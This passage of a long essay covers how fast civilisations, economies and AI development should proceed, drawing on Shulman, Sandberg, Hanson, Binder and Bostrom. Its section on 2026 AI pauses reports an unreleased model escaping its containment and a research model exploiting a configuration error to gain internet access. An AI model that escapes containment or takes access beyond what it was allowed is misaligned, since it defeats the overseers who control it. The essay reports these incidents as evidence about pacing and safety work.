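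### Shulman's two civilisations

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 on his own blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race just as hard until they reached the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then start creating good lives.

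The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do after the race. But any such probe already needs a vast store of astronomical and technical knowledge, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days' travel. Collisions with dust and rock, or uneven gaps between stars, would affect the result far more.

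The expansion of the universe ends the race long before a speed advantage of one trillionth could decide it. With endless room, even that advantage would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond. Shulman adds that computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the probes' aims need not drift as those of living things do. The incentive to use up resources to expand faster also fades as the universe fills up. A colony in the last reachable galaxy has nowhere to send ships, so it gains nothing by taking its star system apart to build them.

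The argument depends on the speed penalty being very small. If the Eudaimonians' probes were a millionth slower, they would reach the farthest galaxies 10,000 years late and could lose nearly all of the ones both sides wanted. Shulman's figure of a trillionth is a guess, but a written instruction adds so little to a ship that the true penalty could easily be that low.

Self-control is harder to guarantee. One commenter on the post, apparently Hanson, agrees that patient racers could keep a large share of the unburned resources, but says this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another comment points out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

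The commenters also discuss whether settlers could defend what they had won. If attack were easy, settlers might have to put all their resources into weapons. One reply, apparently Shulman's, is that stars are very far apart, though the need for defence could still spoil a plan to draw energy from a star system over trillions of years. The owners could still use the resources quickly for computing, so fear of attack might make even a thrifty civilisation consume them early. Sandberg assumes that settlers can keep what they claim, because they could threaten to turn it all into waste energy before an invader got it. That threat would deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not one who only wanted the owners gone.

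### When it pays to wait

Sandberg also considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If one has more resources, it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its surplus energy to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but if the stronger group found out, it could concentrate on them too and still arrive first. The weaker group therefore has to rely on secrecy or luck. Luck matters most when both sides have reached the highest speed that a probe can survive. Extra resources then only provide more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets.

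But the side with more resources need not leave first. Suppose one ship sets out now at speed v1 for a target at distance L, and another waits d years and then travels at speed v2. The later ship wins if

L/v1 > d + L/v2

This rule explains the earlier result that, on a journey of a billion light-years at almost the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. At half the speed of light, the journey takes two billion years, and the same proportional gain saves two years.

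A delayed launch is much harder to make up for when the target is nearby. A ship travelling at half the speed of light takes eight years to reach a star four light-years away. A ship that leaves a year later has only seven years to get there, so it must travel about 14% faster to arrive at the same time.

Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology had stopped improving. The group with more resources would then win, which gives the weaker group a reason to launch early and in secret.

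A group that waits can also use the time to gather resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, the target is 200 light-years away. The first group spends 80% of a solar system's resources on an immediate launch at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The second can manage only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take about 360 years. If it first settles nearby systems and then uses their energy for a faster final trip, it arrives after 214 years. To arrive first, it must spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources. The first group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its early launch a major strategic mistake.

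In a race to distant galaxies, a group could take its time over launching, but it could not safely leave nearby resources to its rivals. It would also need to agree on rules with them before anyone went far, because, Sandberg warns, groups separated by great distances can no longer enforce any agreement. A government that sent an order to a colony a thousand light-years away would wait at least 2,000 years to hear whether the colony had obeyed.

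Hanson (2008) likewise argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that whether our descendants plunder or conserve their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during one crucial era. Animals and plants coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe, so biologists can predict much of their behaviour from competition. People could coordinate more widely, but probably only while they still live close enough together to make and enforce agreements.

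### Binder's case that someone would say yes

Rivals on Earth don't have a billion-year journey over which to make up for a late start. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but thinks that stopping one would be very hard. If one American state banned robots, their owners would build in the next. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would still have to stop every other country from developing or importing robots and AI. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes," because the temptation would never go away. Any country that allowed robots and AI would be far richer within a few years.

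In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and Binder expects much of this advantage to be military. An automated country would need no workers to make its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so even a small population could support a powerful army. He thinks countries and companies would therefore reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another.

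Growing more slowly eventually leaves a country further behind than starting late. If two countries both double their production every year, the one with a two-year lead stays four times as large. But if they start level and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years, the first is 32 times as large after ten years, and the gap keeps widening. This is a serious problem for Vollrath's view that people would stop expanding once they had enough. A country that feared its neighbour might keep building factories for decades after its citizens had stopped wanting more goods.

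Binder's argument is weaker as a prediction that restraint must fail, because a country willing to build an automated economy would also need the means to do it, and other countries would have to let it. He says such an economy could be built almost anywhere. That's probably true once robots are common, but the first one would need advanced chips and precision machinery, and the few countries that can make these could refuse to sell them.

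A small country would also take time to become dangerous. If it began with 1% of its rivals' industry and doubled that every year while they barely grew, it would need more than six years to catch up. Its rivals could cut off its supplies, attack it, or lift their own ban and expand from a base many times larger. They can safely hold back as long as they can see what it is doing and respond quickly. Rivals of equal size would have much less time, because one that started expanding would be twice as large as the others after a year.

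### What could hold everyone back

A dominant power could set a slow pace without governing the whole world, since a lead of four to one or more might be enough to stop anyone else from racing. But it would probably have gained that lead by racing, so like Shulman's Eudaimonians, it would have to expand as aggressively as its competitors and then stop. It would also have to stay united, because companies or regions within it could restart the competition. Everyone else would have to accept the pace it chose.

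Several powers could instead agree to go slowly together. Each would have to prefer this to a race and know that the others were keeping their word. How much a cheat gains depends on how long it can hide. If everyone else's production stays level while the cheat's doubles every year, its production after t years is 2^t times what it was.

| Time before the others notice | Cheat's lead in production |
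|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% |
| 6 months | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 300% |

Inspectors who could find cheating within a few months would therefore remove most of the reward for cheating. This seems possible for heavy industry, since new mines, power stations and factories are hard to hide from satellites. AI research would be far harder to inspect, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a model for customers or training a more capable one. A few months' lead could also matter much more in an intelligence explosion than it does in the table. Countries could probably keep an agreement limiting robot factories more easily than one limiting AI research, even though the research would come first.

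Strong defences would also make restraint safer. If a small country could hold out against a much larger one, it would lose prestige and bargaining power by falling behind, but not its independence. Nobody knows whether advanced technology would favour defence in this way.

### The pauses of 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 was a small test of these ideas. It is only indirect evidence about robot factories or distant galaxies, because the companies were competing over capability. But several of them said openly that they would prefer a slower race, and we can see how far they acted on this.

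In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such a policy would do little to restrain companies in a close race, because every company could say that it was not far enough ahead.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories said that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the tools to pace the whole industry did not yet exist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

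Some companies did slow down on their own. In August OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed system meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its systems. They found several, including some that reached the live internet, and the company says it fixed them. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026).

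Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) includes a report by two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, that found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

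On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks. This was the company's longest announced delay, and no accident had prompted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wanted the model to meet a higher safety standard first and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

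A simple theory in which competitors never hold back would not have predicted this. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only 11 days earlier, yet its share price rose by 16% on the day of the announcement. (A broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major stock index, so investors were not necessarily applauding the delay.)

Still, the pauses were short. In an economy that doubled every year, an 11-day pause would leave a country about 2% behind a rival that carried on, and a six-week pause about 8% behind. OpenAI also had urgent repairs to make, so it might have stopped even if it didn't care about the general pace of AI. Neither company has shown that it would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it.

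Both companies' leaders say that a longer slowdown would need rules for everyone. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. He also proposes a delay of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help develop its successor. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as companies proved that their safeguards worked. But they don't explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article.

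OpenAI's proposal also shows how hard it is to verify a limit. The company suggests measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which reflects how accurately the model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Amodei's plan looks more promising. It would place independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, so they could see what the company was training without relying on a single score.

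Even companies that want a joint slowdown face obstacles. If competitors agreed to develop AI more slowly, a court might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last. That may be one reason the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The financial benefit also gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or wanting rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

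Anthropic hopes that by competing at the frontier it can show that responsible practices are workable and pressure others to adopt them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety work. A company in this position could speed up the race even if it sincerely wants to slow it down.

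Governments have so far done little to change these incentives. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary, one-page accord he called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's commitments to internal controls, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations, but no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. In late November, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report.

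On 3 December the signatories met officials at the White House and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for each company to hire an external auditor, and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The auditors might find out whether a company's safeguards work, but they would have no agreed speed limit to check. The accord also covers only American companies, so a signatory that slowed down would have no assurance that its foreign competitors were doing the same.

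## How fast a civilisation ought to go

Whether a pause of six weeks or six million years is worthwhile depends partly on what humanity loses by waiting. One measure of the loss is the number of people who will never live because of the pause. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that humanity loses about 10^29 potential lives for every second it delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies.

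Bostrom takes the supercluster to contain 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer running on one star's energy might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. Each star could therefore support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom gives a lower figure of over 10^13 lives a second, based on ten billion biological humans around each star.

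Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to favour maximum speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about 1% of what they offer. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that humanity survives to settle them outweighs that loss. If we instead measure the loss by the galaxies that move out of reach, about one part in 5 billion a year, the same gain in safety justifies a delay of about 50 million years.

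This argument favours whichever pace is safest, which isn't always the slowest. Suppose humanity runs a 0.1% risk each year of destroying itself through nuclear war or an engineered disease. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk, which is as bad as wasting starlight for ten million years. The argument doesn't establish which pace is safest.

Bostrom's conclusion holds on any view that gives a good life the same weight however many others there are and whenever it takes place, not only on views that measure good by pleasure alone. People with bounded preferences would care much less about the extra galaxies, but they would have at least as much reason to put safety first. According to a forum encyclopedia entry also called *Astronomical Waste*, many writers now use the term to mean the loss if humanity never settles space or settles it badly. That meaning fits Bostrom's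 conclusion better than his title did.

### If people now alive count most

The answer changes if we have no duty to create people who would otherwise never exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by an average of about 40 years. Bostrom considers that a terrible loss, but comparable in scale to the losses from poverty and disease. People now alive would also have a reason to hurry if they had even a small chance of living to enjoy a settled universe, because they would want it to arrive before they died of old age.

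Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this trade-off. He supposes that superintelligence would lead to treatments that kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People could then expect to live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

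(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing the operation isn't safe either.

The 97% depends heavily on the assumption about longer lives. If the treatments added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. It also compares launching today with never launching, when people could instead wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time, in years, is

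t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1))

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m0 (1/40) before the launch and m1 (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative answer, launching at once is best for people now alive.

The table applies the formula to a case in which research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. The last column is for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. It uses a rule from an earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, that says to wait as long as another year of research removes more risk than other dangers add in that year. The column assumes that those dangers amount to 0.1% a year and that a successful launch would end them.

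| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Best wait for the life expectancy of people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

In the middle column, people stop waiting once the risk has fallen to about 19%, while in the last column they wait until it is below 1%. The gap shrinks if other dangers are greater. If those amounted to 1% a year, then in the first row someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait 16 months instead of 22 years.

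People now alive would do best to wait longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research reduced it by only 1% a year, they would do best to launch immediately, because they would die before waiting helped much. If research reduced it by 90% a year, they would wait less than two years, because the work would soon be done.

According to Bostrom, people who care less about the distant future would wait longer, unless they expect life after the launch to be much better than life now. People who value their next ten years more than ten years in the far future would also wait longer. People who are old, ill or poor would prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Safety research would probably speed up once a superintelligent system existed, because researchers could study it directly. Bostrom therefore suggests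 moving quickly until such a system exists ("swift to harbor") and then being prepared to pause before using it widely ("slow to berth").

He doesn't present this as a policy. A pause might, for example, push the work into less careful countries or become permanent. He also says in the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has set aside the question of which date would be best for humanity's long-term survival.

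Because of that omission, the formula treats the death of everyone as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Most people would see a difference, because they care about their grandchildren's children and about whether anyone will be left to read their books or remember their country. Someone who gave even modest weight to these concerns would accept far less than a 19% risk.

Even someone who accepts the formula has reason to rush only superintelligence and the medicine it might bring. Extending lives would require laboratories and hospitals, but not a Dyson swarm. Once people expected to live for 1,400 years, they would be about 35 times less likely than now to die in any given year, so they could be patient about everything else.

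### The long reflection

Some philosophers think that humanity should undertake a long reflection, making itself safe and then deciding what it wants before it does anything irreversible. Ord, who describes the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), suggests that this could take centuries or more, while MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

The main reason for waiting is that ethical theories can disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy. Suppose it could support a trillion people whose lives are just worth living, with a welfare of 1 each. If the value of a population is its total welfare, these people add a trillion units of value. But some philosophers subtract a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If that level is 10, each life counts as −9, and the same population has a value of minus nine trillion. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post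 that defends Ord's idea, uses these two theories as an example of such a conflict. It also points out that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

Most activity, such as curing diseases and building factories, could continue during the reflection. According to the post, Ord didn't intend an exact plan, and nobody could realistically freeze all progress for a thousand years. The restraint would apply to large steps that later generations couldn't undo, such as sending probes to other galaxies. Some cases would be hard to classify. For instance, taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm would be irreversible but would use up only one small planet.

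A simple model can be used to estimate how long reflection might be worthwhile. Suppose that after t years of reflection, a civilisation can expect to lose 1/t of the value of its future to its remaining mistakes. The loss would be 1% after a century and 0.1% after a thousand years. Near year t, one more year of reflection reduces the expected loss by about 1/t² of the future's value. If that year also puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of range, the civilisation should stop reflecting when t² reaches 5 billion, after about 71,000 years.

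If machines thought a thousand times faster, the remaining loss would be 1/(1,000t), and the best time to stop would be after about 2,200 years. *For A Deep Reflection* expects a much shorter period of reflection. It suggests that AI might make more progress on these questions in a few years than people could in a thousand. But people would still need time to understand the machines' conclusions, argue about them and decide whether to accept them. If humanity adopted a plan it didn't understand, it would be relying on its machines' judgement instead of its own.

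The model also shows why safety has to come first. If a civilisation had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying itself each year, that risk would matter thousands of times more than the galaxies lost by waiting, and the civilisation should stop reflecting after about 1,000 years at human speed, or about 32 at machine speed.

### Objections to reflecting first

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects to the whole proposal because stopping everyone from taking irreversible steps for centuries would require an authority with power over the whole world. That authority might become corrupt or refuse to give up its power, and it could decide which ideas people were free to consider. The reflection could then lead to a bad future that nobody can change, which is what it was meant to prevent.

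Such an authority might also keep postponing the end of the reflection without any bad intentions. Bostrom describes how this could happen with a pause in AI development. If the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but a single world authority would have no competitors. This is a serious objection to a long reflection with one central authority. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that bans only a few acts, such as launching probes to other galaxies, though rivals might not keep it.

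Hanson may also disagree with the goal of the long reflection. A commenter on the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that Hanson isn't trying to make the distant future good by present human values, so he has little reason to want a process designed to do that. Someone without that aim would reject the long reflection even if a trustworthy authority could run it.

Other critics doubt that people would think well while delaying expansion. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argues similarly that any step in a long chain of reasoning may be wrong, so people need to check their ideas by trying them out. This reader would let reflection and expansion go on together. Trying things out is often the best way to learn,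 but it is a poor way to test a decision that nobody can reverse. Small settlements in the solar system could test many ideas about how to live without committing whole galaxies to any of them.

*thinking (ever better) will continue*, a note in an online series, challenges the idea that thinking could be a separate stage of history. Its author expects there will always be major problems left to solve, including how to think better, and that advanced minds would spend most of their time thinking and enjoy it. The author therefore thinks it would be very odd for history to consist of a period of thought followed by a period of action, but finds it plausible that energy use might grow in a burst and then much more slowly over a long era.

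The note is persuasive about a reflection that is supposed to end with ethics solved. But people can make a decision before they have settled every question in a subject, just as surgeons operate while medical research continues. Ord asks only that humanity be confident enough about its broad direction before each irreversible step. So the long reflection would probably be a series of delays before particular decisions, and a civilisation might consider one decision while carrying out another.

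### Whether people would choose gradual change

The arguments so far are mainly about survival and distant galaxies, whereas *Against Explosive Growth* considers what sudden change would be like for the people who live through it. The post responds to Carl Shulman's prediction on a podcast that output could double every year or even every six months, partly because people would want to be that rich. It agrees that this is fairly likely if nothing changes, but argues that it would probably be a calamity. It predicts that people would not choose explosive growth this century if they first had time to reflect on what they valued.

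The reasons against explosive growth are mostly about human nature. People like variety on the scale of the seasons but dislike shocks. They want to feel useful, to earn things and to belong to a community whose members need one another, and they would accept some inconvenience to keep these. They value wilderness and old ways of doing things, and most would want to remain recognisably human. If explosive growth happened anyway, that would suggest AI was serving profit, power or instant gratification instead of what people would want on reflection.

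The author calls the argument a "hot take" and has only low to medium confidence in what people would choose. Some behaviour of people who became rich fits the argument, such as most lottery winners continuing to work, perhaps partly because they like to feel useful. But rich societies have taken most of the gains from growth as goods and services, which doesn't suggest a strong wish to slow down. The author could reply that people don't always buy what they would want after careful thought, which may be true but makes the claim hard to test. Gradual change also appeals more to someone with a comfortable life than to someone whose child is dying of a disease that better technology could cure.

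A reply below the post accepts much of the argument about daily life but not the conclusion about growth. The commenter argues that a friendly superintelligence could pay attention to small things and let people develop at their own pace. The commenter agrees that suddenly solving all the world's problems would cause many difficulties, but doesn't think they justify letting people go on dying. The superintelligence could give people some very advanced infrastructure immediately, even if it did little else for a while.

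In a town where this happens, a new clinic might cure almost every illness, and power might come from collectors in a distant desert. The school, the shops and the Saturday market would stay as they were until the residents decided to change them.

Industry and daily life can't be completely separate, though. If nobody in the town died of old age, a judge appointed at 40 might stay in office for centuries, and a daughter might never inherit the family farm. People whose jobs had disappeared would have to find other ways to be useful, and might face higher prices during the early building boom. Still, most of the objections in *Against Explosive Growth* are to sudden changes in how people live, and a civilisation could avoid many of those changes without keeping its industry small.

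### The best rate for a mind to grow

People might eventually alter their own minds as well as their surroundings. In a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, considered how quickly they should do so. *Complex Novelty* begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software. Peer has written hundreds of operas and made discoveries in mathematics. He has now altered himself to love carving table legs, and has made 162,329.

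Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, because Peer learns nothing new from the last leg. He argues that learning is fun, but that it uses up fun. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. A larger cube might be difficult too, but it won't provide the same surprise.

A mind that stays the same will gradually run out of problems that are hard enough to be interesting but not too hard to attempt. A more intelligent mind learns faster, so it uses up these problems sooner, but it can also enjoy problems that a less intelligent mind couldn't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the supply of enjoyable problems grows much faster than brain size. For example, human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he believes people can have much more than four times as much fun.

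He concludes that a mind should grow within a certain range of speeds. It should grow at least fast enough to make sense of its own experiences, so that new knowledge connects with old instead of accumulating as disconnected memories. He gives the upper limit in *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, where he says people shouldn't become more intelligent faster than they can absorb their new intelligence.

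Yudkowsky doesn't put a number on either limit. Both are relative to the time a mind experiences, so a simulated person who thought a thousand times faster than we do might grow a thousand times faster in calendar time. For biological people, the upper limit is a good reason to live slowly. Children's minds grow rapidly for years, but the adults around them already understand the world they are growing into. If everyone's mind grew at once, nobody would already have that understanding.

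In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky asks how much matter a growing mind would need. He supposes that a life has to get 2% better every year, because people soon get used to improvements, and that fun grows with the cube of brain size. The brain must then grow by about 0.66% a year, which makes it ten times as large every 350 years. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so he calculates that the growth could last at most about 28,000 years. (If we start from the 10^26 or so atoms in a human brain, it's about 19,000.) The speed of light would stop the growth even sooner.

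A mind that grew by a fixed amount each year would use far less. If it added 2% of its original size each year, it would be only about 20,000 times as large after a million years. Yudkowsky thinks such growth might continue until the end of the universe. How quickly a civilisation needs to use its resources therefore depends partly on whether its members need to improve by a constant percentage each year or only by a constant amount.

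It might also be possible to improve lives without using more matter. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson once told him he knew of no law limiting the economic value of an atom. People could also try to get used to good things more slowly, so that they wouldn't need ever larger improvements. Yudkowsky worries that this would come close to tampering with boredom, which stops people from spending their lives making table legs. If people could make the change safely, they could live well for much longer on the same resources.

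### Whether interesting things run out

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life at technological maturity, Bostrom considers whether life would still be interesting enough. People could use their technology to switch off boredom. But Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, alters his own mind so that he enjoys carving table legs, and his enjoyment doesn't make the table legs interesting. Bostrom therefore also asks whether life could still be interesting in itself, however people felt about it.

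Some interesting experiences can happen only once. A civilisation can discover evolution only once, and an individual can be surprised by it only once. Simple pleasures can be repeated. People enjoy a good dinner even though they ate one yesterday, because they are hungry again. In the terms used earlier for resources, great discoveries can be used up, like ore, while the pleasure of eating is renewed, more like sunlight.

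It might make sense to slow down science so that people still have discoveries to make. If machines made every important discovery within ten years, they would use up work that might have interested human scientists for thousands of years. But slower medical research would cost lives, and most people would surely prefer a cure to the chance of finding it themselves. The same goes for cheap energy and protection from disasters. Slowing science to keep it interesting makes more sense for questions with no practical use, such as some problems in pure mathematics.

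A civilisation could also let its machines find the answers and keep them from anyone who wanted to work them out alone. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that telling people truths they haven't worked out doesn't always help them. People already solve crosswords even when the answers are on another page. However, Yudkowsky warns that an easy way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to those who refuse to use it. A reader of *Complex Novelty* likewise thinks learning something slowly would be no true victory if a machine could put the knowledge straight into your brain.

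Forgetting might renew some of an individual's supply of interesting experiences, as it does for someone who rereads a detective story after twenty years. New people would renew a civilisation's supply, since every child can discover for the first time what adults already know. But children would also use more resources, so a civilisation that relied on them to renew it couldn't let its population grow quickly for long. Running out of interesting experiences is therefore at most a reason for individuals to live and learn slowly, and little reason to delay superintelligence or leave factories unbuilt.

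### Slow starts and slow lives

Of all these considerations, humanity's survival gives the strongest reason to delay superintelligence, but only for as long as the delay makes the launch safer. People now alive have an interest in an earlier launch. Better safety research would narrow this disagreement more than further moral argument would. With an initial risk of 10%, if research halved the risk each year instead of reducing it by a tenth, the best wait would be about a year and a half for people now alive and six years for humanity's survival. The gap between the two would fall from 22 years to less than five.

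The case for reflection applies to a later stage, when little would be lost by waiting even thousands of years before making irreversible decisions about other galaxies. It doesn't require poor countries to stay poor or hospitals to go without new treatments. The wish for gradual change and the limits on mental growth are reasons for a slow pace of life, but they don't imply that machines in a desert or in orbit should build more slowly, as long as people can control what reaches their homes and minds.

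Delaying superintelligence would be hardest on the old and the sick, who might die before it arrived. A civilisation that chose to wait could reduce this harm by spending heavily on ordinary medicine. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying before it arrived than they now face over ten years.

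## How long the transition would last

Estimates of the transition's length range from eighteen months to several decades, partly because they use different end points. Some end the transition when machines become far more intelligent than people, others when the world economy is growing much faster, and others when most offices have adopted the technology. Only two earlier changes of pace, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, were on a similar scale.

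### Two earlier changes of pace

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides the history of world output into three periods of steady growth. Hanson's data go back two million years, and for most of that time they are estimates of population. These can stand in for output because people lived close to subsistence and extra output mainly fed extra people.

| Way of life | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
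|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. According to Hanson, this is because the switch to industry was gradual and still incomplete in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he says that farming took a few thousand years to replace hunting as the main source of growth, and industry took a few hundred to replace farming. Each switch was shorter than the doubling time of the economy it replaced, so a third on the same pattern would take less than 15 years, the doubling time of the industrial economy. If the first two switches took 3,000 and 300 years, they lasted about 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time and a third of the farming economy's.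 At the same fractions of 15 years, the next switch might take about two months or five years.

Hanson calculates that if the next switch to faster growth were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Two years after that, output might have grown a millionfold. In the earlier switches, growth sped up 60 to 250 times, which would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. His 2000 paper gives about two weeks because it starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years.

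The forecast rests on only two past switches, and it depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Hanson also fitted a model with an extra period of growth between farming and modern industry. It matches the data almost as well as the model he prefers, but its forecasts for the next doubling time run from 18 days to four years. When he tested both models on data up to 1900, the second model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, very close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

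Growth since 2000 hasn't supported the preferred model either. Under that model, output should have been speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time, but it took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. By December 2000 Hanson was already claiming only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and faster period of growth within a century.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as fairly certain that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether this is a new kind of growth or the latest stage of a smooth acceleration. David Roodman tested the second possibility for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. On the curve he fitted, each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the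 curve reaches infinite output around 2047, give or take 16 years.

Roodman's curve ends in infinite output. He doesn't expect that to happen, and takes it as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. The last stage of the curve, with growth above 30% a year, would last about seven years.

The curve also fits badly at the points that matter most here. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of Roodman's simulations, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past. Since 1990 growth has been slower than the model predicts. The predicted date of infinite growth also depends on the period used. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, extrapolating from growth between AD 500 and 1000 gives a date of about 2100, while extrapolating from growth between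 1300 and 1950 gives one in the late twentieth century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues similarly projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved, because richer families began to have fewer children.

Davidson concludes that another speed-up in growth deserves some probability, because growth has sped up enormously over history and nobody fully understands why. That seems about right. We can't tell from the historical record whether the transition would take months or decades. Hanson gives a useful upper bound for the burst of growth itself. If output doubled only every two years, a burst of twenty doublings would end after forty years.

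### A century of progress in a decade

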